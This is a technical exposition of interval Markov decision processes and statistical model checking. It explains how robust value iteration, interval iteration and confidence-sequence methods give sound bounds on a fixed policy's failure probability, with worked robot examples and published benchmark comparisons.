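An interval MDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $u$ instead of a single probability. As Haddad and Monmege define it in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2016), an action's next-state distribution can be any $P$ in the set

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \Big\{P :\; \ell(s' \mid s,a) \le P(s') \le u(s' \mid s,a) \text{ for every } s', \;\; \sum_{s'} P(s') = 1\Big\}.$$

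The lower limits must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, since otherwise no distribution would fit.

A fixed policy leaves one action in each state and so turns the interval MDP into an interval Markov chain. This represents a whole family of ordinary Markov chains, one for every way of picking a permitted distribution in each state. The failure probability differs from chain to chain, and the bounds for the policy are its extremes over the family:

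$$L^\pi(s) = \min_{M} p_M(s), \qquad U^\pi(s) = \max_{M} p_M(s).$$

Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, define the bounds for a single policy this way. They use an earlier result that a single chain in the family has the lowest value in every state, and another has the highest. Computing the bounds state by state therefore does not make them looser.

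Take the doorway robot again, and suppose that the tester knows its probabilities only roughly:

| Action | Through | Crashed | Still in Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 |
| Creep | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

If each attempt to creep ends in a crash with probability $c$ and in a safe passage with probability $t$, the creeping robot's failure probability is $c/(c+t)$. It is highest at $c = 0.03$ and $t = 0.42$, which gives 0.067, and lowest at $c = 0.01$ and $t = 0.54$, which gives 0.018.

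### What bounds over all policies say about one policy

Most published algorithms optimise over policies as well as over probabilities, because their purpose is to design a policy or to verify a system whatever its controller does. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) describes a software package in which the user chooses a minimum or maximum separately for the policy and for the probabilities. That makes four combinations, and only two of them bound the failure probability of a given policy. For the doorway they come to:

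| Policy | Probabilities | Result | What it means for the policy under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Most favourable | 0.018 | It fails with at least this probability |
| Worst | Least favourable | 0.12 | It fails with at most this probability |
| Best | Least favourable | 0.067 | No upper bound below this can follow from these ranges |
| Worst | Most favourable | 0.08 | No lower bound above this can follow from these ranges |

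The third row is the usual "robust" value in the literature. It is an upper bound on failure probability for the best policy only, so it may not hold for the policy under test. For example, a robot that always goes can crash 12% of the time. The value still helps in deciding whether to retrain the robot. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.05, no policy in this model can be certified until the tester narrows the ranges, so retraining would be pointless.

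To get bounds for the policy under test, the tester deletes every action that the policy does not take. This leaves one action in each state, so it no longer matters whether the algorithm looks for the best or the worst policy. The same software returns $L^\pi$ or $U^\pi$ depending on how it chooses probabilities from their ranges.

If the tester has queried the policy in only some states, the model keeps every action in the untested states, as in importance-driven testing. The first two rows of the table then give bounds that hold for any choices the policy makes in those states and any transition probabilities within the ranges. Narrowing the ranges tightens these bounds, as does querying the policy in more states.

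### Robust value iteration

The usual way to compute these bounds is robust value iteration, which adds an inner optimisation to each step of ordinary value iteration. For a fixed policy $\pi$ the two updates are

$$L_{k+1}(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, L_k(s'), \qquad U_{k+1}(s) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, U_k(s').$$

In the example below, the policy's action in some state leads to a safe end, a near miss or a failure, and the failure probability after a near miss is between 0.1 and 0.3. To find the upper bound, we first give every outcome its lower limit. These limits add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 to distribute. We give as much of it as possible to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, until nothing is left. Failure gets 0.03, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.04. The near miss gets 0.07, which brings it to 0.10, and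 the safe end gets the remaining 0.01. For the lower bound, we distribute the remainder from the best outcome to the worst.

| Outcome | Range | Later failure probability | Distribution for the upper bound | Distribution for the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe end | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Near miss | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Failure | 0.01 to 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

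The new bounds are

$$U = 0.04 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.3 = 0.07, \qquad L = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.1 = 0.014 .$$

This greedy assignment is optimal because in any other permitted distribution, some probability could move from a better outcome to a worse one, which would raise the total. Haddad and Monmege note that the extremes always occur at distributions where at most one probability lies strictly inside its range, like the 0.86 and the 0.04 for the near miss above. The number of such distributions can grow exponentially with the number of next states, but the greedy method is fast because it only has to sort the next states, not list the distributions.

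In this example, more data would help most with the probability of immediate failure, whose range accounts for 0.03 of the 0.056 gap between the bounds. If the tester knew that a near miss leads to failure with probability exactly 0.2, the bounds would narrow only to 0.018 and 0.06.

A small range in a per-step probability becomes much wider over a long run. If the probability of a crash at each step is between 0.0001 and 0.0011, the probability of a crash within 200 steps is between about 0.02 and 0.20.

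The bounds can also be wider than the tester's real uncertainty, because an interval MDP treats the ranges in different states as independent. Suppose a drone flies through two gaps in a steady wind of unknown direction. Wind from the left makes the crash probability 0.05 at the first gap and 0.01 at the second, and wind from the right does the reverse. The failure probability is about 0.06 either way. The interval model has a range of 0.01 to 0.05 at each gap and allows both gaps to have their lowest probability or both their highest, so its bounds are sound but loose, at about 0.02 and 0.10.

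*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that, because of this independence, the bounds for interval models without a step limit are the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or vary from step to step within their ranges. With a step limit, robust value iteration still allows for varying probabilities, so its bounds may be slightly wider than necessary when the probabilities are fixed.

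### Runs without a step limit

Without a step limit, the values in robust value iteration converge, as Wu and Koutsoukos proved for interval models. But as in ordinary value iteration, a small change in the last sweep does not show that the values are close to the right answer.

Haddad and Monmege show how far off they can be with a Markov chain of 21 states in a row. A run starts in the middle and steps left or right with equal probability. Each later step takes it one state further out or back to the middle, each with probability ½. The left end is a failure and the right end is a success, so by symmetry the failure probability is ½.

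Value iteration starts with a value of 1 at the left end and 0 elsewhere. The first sweep raises the neighbouring state's value to ½, the second raises the next one to ¼, and so on. The tenth sweep reaches the middle state and raises its value from 0 to 1/1,024. This is the largest change in that sweep, so a program that stops when no value changes by more than 0.001 stops here and reports a failure probability of 0.00098. The model checker PRISM did this and gave no warning. It ran for 780 sweeps and reported 0.198 when the threshold was on relative change instead.

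Baier, Klein and colleagues repeated the test on a 41-state version in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*. PRISM returned about 0.194 and another tool, MRMC, returned 0.

The values from below leave out later failures, and the size of the last change does not limit how likely those are. A tester could calculate in advance how many sweeps are always enough, but the number is usually enormous. Haddad and Monmege's own formula uses the smallest transition probability $\eta$ and the number of steps $I$ within which a run can always end, whatever choices remain open:

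$$I \left\lceil \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln(1-\eta^{I})} \right\rceil .$$

For the chain with 21 states and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this gives about 70,700 sweeps. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $I = 20$, it gives more than $10^{21}$.

### Iterating from both sides

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) recounts that two groups independently discovered interval iteration, which supplies a sound stopping rule, in 2014. One was Haddad and Monmege, and the other was Brázdil and several of the same co-authors. In both versions, the second computation, which gives the upper bound, starts with 0 at safe ends and 1 everywhere else.

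In a Markov chain, the upper value after $k$ sweeps is the probability that a run has not ended safely within $k$ steps. The difference between the upper and lower values is the probability that the run is still going after $k$ steps, and the iteration stops when this difference is at most $\varepsilon$.

On the 21-state chain, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is still 0.998 after ten sweeps, which is too wide to be useful. Haddad and Monmege's program needed 10,548 sweeps to reduce the gap to 0.001, with bounds of 0.4995 and 0.5005.

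For an interval Markov chain, the tester can approximate both $L^\pi$ and $U^\pi$ from below and from above, but reports only two of the four resulting sequences. Iterating from below with the most favourable probabilities gives a valid lower bound on the failure probability after every sweep, and iterating from above with the least favourable ones gives a valid upper bound. The tester can therefore stop after any sweep if computing time runs out. The other two sequences show how much of the gap between the reported bounds more sweeps would remove, and how much only narrower ranges would reduce.

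The guarantee takes little extra time. Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their two-sided program with PRISM on four interval models of about 21,000 to 217,000 states. Their program took between 52 and 88 seconds, and PRISM took between 25 and 111. They report that both PRISM and the *IntervalMDP.jl* package used unsound stopping rules for interval models. PRISM's answers still agreed with those of the two-sided program, so its rule is often harmless, but users cannot tell from the output when it is not.

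### End components

Iteration from above gets stuck when a run can wait forever without risk, and in an interval model the ranges alone can permit this. Imagine a robot that waits for a door to open. At each step the door opens with a probability $q$ between 0 and 0.2, and once it is open the robot fails with probability at most 0.1. The update for the upper bound while waiting is

$$U \;\leftarrow\; \max_{0 \le q \le 0.2} \big[(1-q)\,U + 0.1\,q\big].$$

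Starting from $U = 1$, the maximum is at $q = 0$ in every sweep, so $U$ stays at 1. Yet the highest possible failure probability is 0.1, because a robot that waits forever never fails. Every number from 0.1 to 1 solves the equation. The smallest solution is the correct one, but iteration from above stops at the largest.

The waiting state is an end component, which is a set of states and choices that can keep a run inside the set forever while letting it move from any state in the set to any other. The choices may be actions in untested states or distributions within the ranges. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components as the only obstacle to convergence from above.

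Sets of states that a run can stay in forever are easy to handle when the policy is fixed and the tester knows which transitions are possible. Meggendorfer and colleagues call the second condition the constant-support assumption. It means that all permitted distributions for an action allow the same next states, so no range runs from 0 to a positive number. Under these two conditions, a run cannot leave such a set once it enters. A graph search finds all such sets, and if a set contains no failure, its failure probability is 0.

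When a run may either stay in an end component or leave it, there are two standard remedies. The first is to collapse the component. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes replacing each end component with a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. This preserves the highest failure probability, because a run inside the component can reach any exit and staying does not make failure more likely.

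In an interval model, the same action can permit both staying and leaving, as with the door. Haddad and Monmege split such an action into versions, each with a small positive minimum probability for one of the ways out. They set this minimum to 1 divided by the common denominator of the endpoints of the action's ranges. The door's endpoints of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 have the common denominator 5, so the door now opens with probability at least 0.2 and the upper bound quickly falls to 0.1. Haddad and Monmege prove that the split never changes the highest failure probability. A larger minimum would often speed up convergence, but finding the largest safe one is computationally hard in general.

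The lowest failure probability is simpler to handle. If a run can stay in a component without failing, the most favourable choices keep it there, so the value is 0.

The second remedy, deflating, keeps the states in place and lowers their upper bounds to the highest value available by exiting the component. For the waiting robot, this reduces $U$ from 1 to 0.1 in one step. Ashok and colleagues use deflating in their sampling algorithm. Deflating suits a tester who is still discovering states, because the tester does not have to rebuild the model whenever a component turns out to be larger than it looked.

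Neither remedy is needed if the probability of leaving has a positive lower limit, however small, but iteration may be slow. If the door opens with probability at least 0.001, the upper bound converges to 0.1, but it takes about 6,800 sweeps to come within 0.001 of that value.

End components are harder to handle for the robust value in the third row of the earlier table, where the policy minimises failure and an imaginary adversary picks probabilities that maximise it. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that when ranges include 0, the adversary may be able to keep a run in one part of a component. The component's states can then have different values, so collapsing them into one would be wrong. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) uses repeated deflation to handle a harder version, in which both players choose at the same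 time. A tester with a fixed policy avoids the conflict between policy and adversary because only the probabilities are left to choose.

### Why a black-box environment needs a minimum probability

In a black-box environment, a state may have next states that no run has reached yet. To allow for them, Ashok and colleagues count all unaccounted-for probability as failure when they compute the upper bound. This works well for short runs, but without a step limit it can make the bound useless.

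Suppose a robot reaches its dock and stays there for all 1,000 steps that the tester observes. With $\delta = 0.05$, the probability of leaving the dock at any one step is at most 0.003. If leaving counts as failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.45 for another 200 steps and 1 for an unlimited run, because an event with a fixed positive probability at each step eventually happens. More observations reduce the 0.003 but never to 0, so the upper bound for an unlimited run stays at 1.

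The tester can avoid this problem by using the assumed lower bound $p_{\min}$ on non-zero transition probabilities. If $p_{\min} = 0.01$, any exit from the dock must have a probability of at least 0.01 per step, but the data bound it above by 0.003. At the stated error level, the tester can therefore conclude that the dock has no exit and that the robot's failure probability there is 0.

The required number of visits follows from the same argument as the number of clean test runs, with $p_{\min}$ in place of the target failure probability. If an exit exists, $n$ visits all miss it with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives

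$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1 - p_{\min})} .$$

Ashok and colleagues give the example of $p_{\min} = 1/3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for which 6 visits are enough. For $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, 459 visits are enough.

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning to sets of several states. In its example, half of all runs reach a target state and the other half seem to move back and forth between two other states forever. If the target is a failure, the failure probability appears to be 0.5. But a single unseen exit from the pair to the target, however improbable, would raise it to 1. To rule this out, the tester needs $n$ visits to each of the two states. Checking two states does not double the error probability, because any exit must start from one of them, and $n$ visits to that state already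 limit the probability of missing it.

A run can pass through several sets that look closed before it reaches one that is closed. Daca and colleagues therefore divide the error budget among these sets, giving the $i$-th one $\delta/2^i$. At $p_{\min} = 0.01$, each new set then requires about 69 more visits to each state than the previous one. They count only the visits after a set first looks closed, because the earlier visits are what made it look closed. An earlier method used $p_{\min}$ and the number of states to fix the length of runs in advance, and that length grew exponentially with the number of states.

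Knowing the possible transitions helps much more than knowing $p_{\min}$. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems, some of which involved an opponent. The final upper and lower bounds were less than 0.1 apart on six problems when the algorithm was given only $p_{\min}$, and on all 16 when it was also given the number of possible next states for each action.

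### When the assumed minimum is wrong

The value of $p_{\min}$ comes from outside the test data. Daca and colleagues mention chemical systems, whose reaction rates have known limits, and models written in PRISM's input language, from which a program can read the smallest probability. A robot in a real building has no comparable specification, so the tester has to assume a value.

An assumed value that is too high can make the upper bound false. The table shows how many visits the formula requires at $\delta = 0.01$ and how likely the tester is to miss an exit whose true probability is 0.001.

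| Assumed $p_{\min}$ | Visits required | Probability of missing the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 459 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 46,050 | about $10^{-20}$ |

Suppose the exit in Daca and colleagues' example has a probability of 0.001 from one of the two states and leads to a failure. A tester who assumes $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and makes 459 visits to each state will declare the pair closed 63% of the time, although the error budget allows only 1%. The tester then sets the failure probability in the pair to 0 and reports an overall upper bound near 0.5, when the true value is 1. More test runs may not correct this, because the algorithm saves time by ending each run as soon as it enters a set already declared closed.

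If the assumed $p_{\min}$ is too low, the bound is still sound but requires more visits, about ten times as many for each factor of ten. A tester who can't defend any value can instead impose a step limit and count unseen transitions as failures. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within that many steps, and it does not depend on $p_{\min}$.

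## Estimating the ranges while testing continues

When the ranges of an interval MDP come from samples, the tester can alternate between sampling and computing bounds on the failure probability until the bounds are tight enough. Most algorithms that do this look for the best value over all policies, but they also work for one fixed policy if the tester first deletes the actions that policy never takes.

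### The loop and its cost

Each round of the loop has three steps.

1. **Sample.** Run the system and count how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. **Infer.** Compute a range for every transition probability from these counts.
3. **Solve.** Use robust value iteration to compute $L$ and $U$ for the resulting interval MDP. Stop if $U - L$ is small enough, and otherwise go back to step 1.

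In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The next states observed after action $a$ in state $s$ are therefore independent draws from one distribution, even if they come from different runs, so the tester can estimate each transition probability like the bias of a coin.

The bounds from step 3 hold if all the ranges are correct at once. To ensure this, the tester divides the error budget over the transitions, as in the Bonferroni correction. With $m$ transitions, each gets $\delta/m$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the range

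$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

after $n$ samples of the state-action pair. Since $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, dividing the budget costs little. The expensive part is that every pair needs its own samples. The table shows what it takes to get every range to within ±0.01 at $\delta = 0.05$ if each pair has two possible next states.

| Transitions | Error budget for each | Samples per pair | Samples in total |
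|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 21,911 | 21,911 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 41,471 | 2.1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 64,497 | 322 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 87,522 | 44 billion |

From the first row to the last, the number of samples per pair only quadruples, but the total grows two-million-fold.

The amount of testing actually needed can be smaller, because many transitions hardly affect the failure probability and can keep wide ranges. It can also be larger, because a tester who has to begin every run at the usual start cannot choose which states get sampled. If one run in 1,000 reaches a certain state, collecting 41,471 samples there takes about 41 million runs.

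### The first practical algorithm

The algorithm that Ashok and colleagues published in 2019 was the first practical version of this loop with PAC guarantees. For each transition that has occurred at least once, it computes only a lower limit on the probability:

$$\ell(s' \mid s,a) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\#(s,a,s')}{\#(s,a)} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_T)}{2\,\#(s,a)}}\right),$$

where $\#$ stands for a count and $\delta_T$ is the transition's share of the error budget. The lower limits add up to less than 1. The lower bound on failure probability treats the missing probability as safe, and the upper bound treats it as failure:

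$$L(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \ell(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s'), \qquad U(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \ell(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s') + \Big(1 - \sum_{s'} \ell(s' \mid s,a)\Big).$$

Suppose an action leads to failure or to a safe end with probability ½ each, and the first five samples contain one failure and four safe ends. With $\delta_T = 0.1$ the margin is 0.48. The safe end then has a probability of at least $0.8 - 0.48 = 0.32$, which lowers the upper bound on failure from 1 to 0.68. After 500 samples the margin is below 0.05. The earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would need more than a billion steps before it changed either bound.

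In a grey-box environment the algorithm can compute tighter bounds. Once every possible next state has occurred, the missing probability must belong to those states. The algorithm therefore multiplies it by their highest $U(s')$ instead of by 1 for the upper bound, and by their lowest $L(s')$ instead of by 0 for the lower bound. If no next state has an upper bound above 0.1, the missing probability adds at most a tenth as much to the upper bound as it otherwise would.

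To allow for repeated rounds, Ashok and colleagues give round $i$ a share $\delta/2^i$ of the error budget and divide it equally over the transitions. The number of transitions is unknown in a black-box environment, but no action can have more than $1/p_{\min}$ next states, so they set

$$\delta_T = \frac{\delta}{2^i} \cdot \frac{p_{\min}}{\text{number of state-action pairs found so far}} .$$

The shares of all rounds add up to $\delta$, so the tester can stop after any round and the latest bounds hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

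In the 30-minute experiments from the previous section, Ashok and colleagues used 10,000 simulated runs per round and repeated each experiment ten times. The problems below come from standard benchmarks, mostly network protocols, and the bounds are for the highest probability of an event such as a disagreement or a crash.

| Problem | States | True value | Bounds, grey box | Width | Bounds, black box | Width |
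|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.1083 | 0.1039 to 0.1133 | 0.009 | 0.0694 to 0.2404 | 0.17 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.5511 | 0.5508 to 0.5514 | 0.0006 | 0.5477 to 0.5564 | 0.009 |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 0.4993 to 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.3792 to 0.6643 | 0.29 |
| wlan | 2,954 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.1332 to 1 | 0.87 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.5 | 0.4968 to 0.5025 | 0.006 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

In wlan, the possible transitions alone make the event certain, whatever their probabilities, so the width of 0 does not show that the method estimates probabilities well. The same is true of every other problem on which the grey-box version reached a width of 0.

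An appendix reports a much worse result for a 41-state chain similar to the one for which PRISM gave a wrong answer. Even in the grey-box setting, the bounds after 30 minutes were 0.11 and 0.99, while the true value was 0.7. A run on this chain takes a great many steps, so small errors in the transition probabilities add up to a large error in the result.

All these widths may be slightly too small because the original program did not divide the error budget properly. Kueffner and colleagues later found this bug.

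The error schedule has a weakness as well. Halving the share at evenly spaced looks keeps a bound from ever becoming tight, and rounds of 10,000 runs are evenly spaced. If every run visits a state-action pair once, its margin can never fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.006 .$$

For a pair that only 1% of runs visit, the limit is 0.06. Ashok and colleagues prove that a variant of their algorithm reaches any precision, but it needs far longer rounds, which they describe as infeasible in practice.

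### Ranges without a guarantee

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, offer two ways of inferring the ranges. One uses Hoeffding's inequality. The other is Bayesian, and it begins with a wide range for each transition, such as 0.0001 to 0.9999, and treats this range as if it came from $n_0$ earlier samples. After $N$ real samples, $k$ of which led to the next state in question, each end $P$ of the range moves to

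$$P' = \frac{n_0 P + k}{n_0 + N} .$$

In the experiments, $n_0$ starts at 10 if the new data fit the old ranges and at 5 if they do not. The smaller value gives the new data more weight, so a range can move or even widen when the data contradict it.

The Bayesian ranges have no PAC guarantee. If 100 of 1,000 samples led to a certain next state, the Bayesian range is 0.099 to 0.109, while the Clopper-Pearson interval at 95% confidence is 0.082 to 0.120. The width of the Bayesian range is about $10/N$, but the random error in the observed frequency shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the range becomes less reliable as data accumulate. If the true probability is 0.1, the range contains it about 34% of the time with a single batch of 1,000 samples, and only about 4% of the time with a single batch of 100,000.

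Suilen and colleagues used these ranges to find good policies quickly, including in environments that change. In all their test environments, the Bayesian version was the first to find an optimal policy. When they swapped the transition probabilities partway through, it was the only method that found the best policy both before and after the change. But the Bayesian version is unsuitable for guaranteeing a bound for a fixed policy.

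The version with Hoeffding's inequality is meant to give a PAC guarantee, but its printed formula is wrong. It computes the margin for a single transition at the full error probability, then divides that margin by the number of transitions. It should instead divide the error probability before computing the margin, which makes the margin slightly wider. With 100 transitions and an error probability of 0.05, the printed formula gives margins about 150 times too narrow. Kueffner and colleagues also list this method among those that reuse the full error probability in every round.

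### Getting more out of each sample

The next improvement concerned only the inference step. In *What Are the Odds?* (preprint 2024, published 2025), Meggendorfer and colleagues study how to get the narrowest ranges from a given set of samples.

Meggendorfer and colleagues first propose replacing Hoeffding's inequality with either the Clopper-Pearson interval or a Wilson interval with a continuity correction. Either one reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 1.3 on average. They use the Wilson version in their combined method, but Clopper-Pearson is safer because the corrected Wilson interval is not quite sound at the high confidence levels that result from dividing $\delta$ over thousands of transitions.

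The second answer is to estimate fewer probabilities. If an action has only one possible next state, its probability is 1 and needs no share of the error budget. If it has two, estimating one probability also gives the other. The tester can ignore the transition probabilities in any state from which failure is certain or impossible. The tester can also ignore them inside an end component, where only the exits matter. If a state has only one way in, the tester can skip it and estimate the probability of passing through it to each state beyond.

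How much this saves depends on what the tester wants to know. To learn the whole model, all the improvements together reduce the worst-case number of samples by a factor of 1.75 on average. The saving is much larger for a single question about the model, because most transitions may then be irrelevant. Meggendorfer and colleagues drew a fixed set of samples for each of nine benchmark questions, computed bounds with the older method, and then measured how small a part of the samples gave equally tight bounds with theirs. Some of the results were:

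| Problem | Width of the bounds | Samples, older method | Samples, improved method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire_dl | 0.08 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 |
| consensus | 0.34 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 |
| wlan_dl | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 |
| zeroconf | 0.07 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 |
| zeroconf_dl | 0.04 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 |

These improvements apply once all the samples have been collected. They do not cover cases where the tester looks at the bounds and then decides to collect more.

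### Dividing the budget over states first

Kueffner and colleagues studied that problem in June 2026. They found that only one of the seven earlier methods that follow the loop, the one by Ashok and colleagues, divides the error budget over rounds. The other six reuse the whole budget in each round, which is the mistake described earlier.

To remedy this, Kueffner and colleagues divide the budget over state-action pairs and run a confidence sequence for each pair, whereas Ashok and colleagues divide it over rounds and then, within each round, over transitions. With 500 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, each sequence has a probability of at most 0.0001 of ever being wrong. With probability at least 0.95, all the ranges and the bounds that the tester computes from them are therefore correct at all times.

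This removes the need for rounds. The tester can recompute the bounds after every sample, use them to decide where to sample next, and stop at any time. Each confidence sequence advances only when the tester visits its own pair, so checking the results doesn't widen the ranges for other pairs. Under the older schedule, each new round halved the budget of every transition, so the ranges widened for transitions with no new samples.

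If the tester does not know the number of pairs in advance, Kueffner and colleagues suggest reserving half the budget for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on.

The method also assumes a grey-box environment. In a black-box one, the tester first uses part of the budget, perhaps half, to find out which transitions exist. For each pair, the tester adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of the next states seen so far. Once the sum exceeds $1 - p_{\min}$, no next states remain unseen, because any other would have a probability of at least $p_{\min}$.

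### Bounding the expected next value directly

A pair with several possible next states would normally need a separate confidence sequence for each, and so a further division of its budget. But value iteration never uses these probabilities one at a time. It needs only the expected value of the next state,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the current lower or upper bound on the failure probability from each state. The value test of Kueffner and colleagues bounds this sum directly.

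It extends the betting game from a single probability to a whole distribution by playing a separate game against each candidate distribution $Q$ over the next states. Before each sample, the gambler predicts a distribution $\hat U$ from the earlier samples. Observing next state $z$ multiplies the gambler's wealth in the game against $Q$ by $\hat U(z)/Q(z)$. As before, the tester rejects every $Q$ for which the wealth exceeds $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the pair's share of the budget. The bounds are the lowest and highest expected values among the remaining distributions.

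With 50 possible next states there are far too many distributions to check one by one, but the extreme ones have a simple form. Let $k(s')$ be the number of times $s'$ has occurred. If every possible next state has occurred at least once, the distribution with the lowest expected value is

$$Q_\eta(s') = \frac{k(s')/(\eta + V(s'))}{\sum_{r} k(r)/(\eta + V(r))}$$

for some number $\eta$. For very large $\eta$ this is just the observed frequencies. As $\eta$ falls, probability moves towards next states with low $V$, and the gambler's wealth in the game against $Q_\eta$ rises. A computer finds the $\eta$ at which the wealth is exactly $1/\delta$ by repeatedly halving an interval. Replacing $V$ with $-V$ gives the upper bound.

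Suppose 1,000 attempts at the manoeuvre from the previous section produced 900 safe ends, 80 near misses and 20 failures. After a near miss, the upper bound on the probability of failing later is 0.3. The observed frequencies give an expected value of $0.08 \times 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.044$. If the pair's share of the budget is 0.05 and the gambler initially spreads the money evenly over all distributions, the worst surviving distribution has probabilities of about 0.862, 0.093 and 0.045, which gives an upper bound of 0.0730.

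Three separate confidence sequences of the same type, each with a third of the budget, would give 0.0734, so the value test gains almost nothing here. Its advantage should grow with the number of next states, since the budget would be split among more separate sequences.

Kueffner and colleagues compared the methods on single distributions with 2 to 50 next states, drawing up to 100,000 samples from each. The value test was always among the most precise. It was sometimes tighter than even Clopper-Pearson intervals that used the whole error allowance at one sample size, because it does not need to estimate individual probabilities.

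### How many samples each method needs

To compare complete algorithms, Kueffner and colleagues ran 20 methods on 15 benchmark MDPs with 62 to about 345,000 states. Each run continued until the bounds reached a target precision or 120 seconds had passed, and they averaged the sample counts over ten repetitions. (The main text mentions 320 combinations of model and method, but the appendix lists 15 models and 20 methods, which makes 300.)

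A method's score is the geometric mean, over the models, of the number of samples it needed divided by the number the best method needed on the same model. Because the mean is geometric, one can compare two methods by dividing their scores. The table shows the steps from the 2019 algorithm to the value test.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, corrected and improved | 50 |
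| Hoeffding ranges, shorter rounds, budget halved each round | 22 |
| Hoeffding ranges, rounds that grow more slowly, shares proportional to $1/i^2$ | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding ranges, budget divided over state-action pairs, no rounds | 3.3 |
| Clopper-Pearson ranges, budget divided over state-action pairs, no rounds | about 2 |
| Value test | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from better scheduling. The first four rows all use Hoeffding's inequality, yet the score falls by a factor of 15 across them. Better statistics for the individual pairs contribute another factor of 2.5. The value test scores only slightly better than the confidence sequences for single transitions, the best of which score 1.5. This fits the example above, since actions in these benchmarks have fewer than three possible next states on average.

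The abstract reports 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. That figure compares the 2019 algorithm with whichever method was best on each model. Compared with the value test alone, the factor is $50/1.3$, or about 38.

Individual results in the appendix vary widely. The 2019 algorithm needed 4.8 times as many samples as the value test on a model called manymecs, 18 times as many on csma, and 32 times as many on evade-mdp, where it took 10 million samples instead of 317,300. On several other models it did not finish within the 120-second limit. Under the scoring rule, an unfinished run counts as twice as many samples as the worst method that finished. On consensus-mec this comes to 188 million samples, almost 400 times the value test's 478,500. The average of 50 therefore depends partly on runs that never finished, so it is less exact than it appears.

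The value test timed out on one model, random-grid, and its score without that model is 1.1. On pacman, an older-style pipeline with Clopper-Pearson ranges needed 34,000 samples instead of 46,800. Kueffner and colleagues also report numerical instability in their program for the value test, and round its results conservatively to keep the bounds correct.

The target precision was never better than 0.05, and for one model it was 0.9, which leaves almost every value from 0 to 1 possible. The experiments don't show how the methods would compare when a tester needs to distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from one of 0.002.

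### When complete runs are cheaper

All these benchmarks involve finding the best value over many policies. For one fixed policy, counting failed runs often takes much less work. Kueffner and colleagues point out that a Markov chain has no choices left to explore, so one can sample complete runs.

A formula from Meggendorfer and colleagues explains the difference. They consider replacing a whole region of the model with the probabilities of leaving it by each exit. The number of probabilities to estimate is then at most

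$$(\text{entries}) \times (\text{combinations of actions inside}) \times (\text{exits}).$$

The middle factor is usually enormous when each state has many actions, but it is 1 for a fixed policy. If we treat the entire run as one region, it has one entry and two exits, failed and not failed. The probability of one exit determines the other, so we only have to estimate one probability and can give it the whole error budget.

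Suppose a robot passes 100 places in turn and crashes at each with probability 0.0005, so its failure probability is about 0.049. In 1,000 complete runs it fails about 49 times, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for $\delta = 0.05$ is 0.036 to 0.064. If a tester instead uses the same runs to estimate a separate crash probability for each place, there are about 975 samples per place, and most places have zero or one crash. Splitting $\delta$ equally among the 100 places gives upper limits that average about 0.0097 per place. Together these limits give an upper bound of about 0.62 on the failure probability, and the lower bound is close to 0.

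Ashok and colleagues tested a model called brp, which describes a file transfer protocol. It is a Markov chain, so there is no policy to choose. The event in question has a probability of 0.0004. After 30 minutes, the grey-box bounds were 0 and 0.0023. The first round alone had 10,000 complete runs, in which the event should have occurred about four times. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from those runs would be about 0.0001 to 0.0010.

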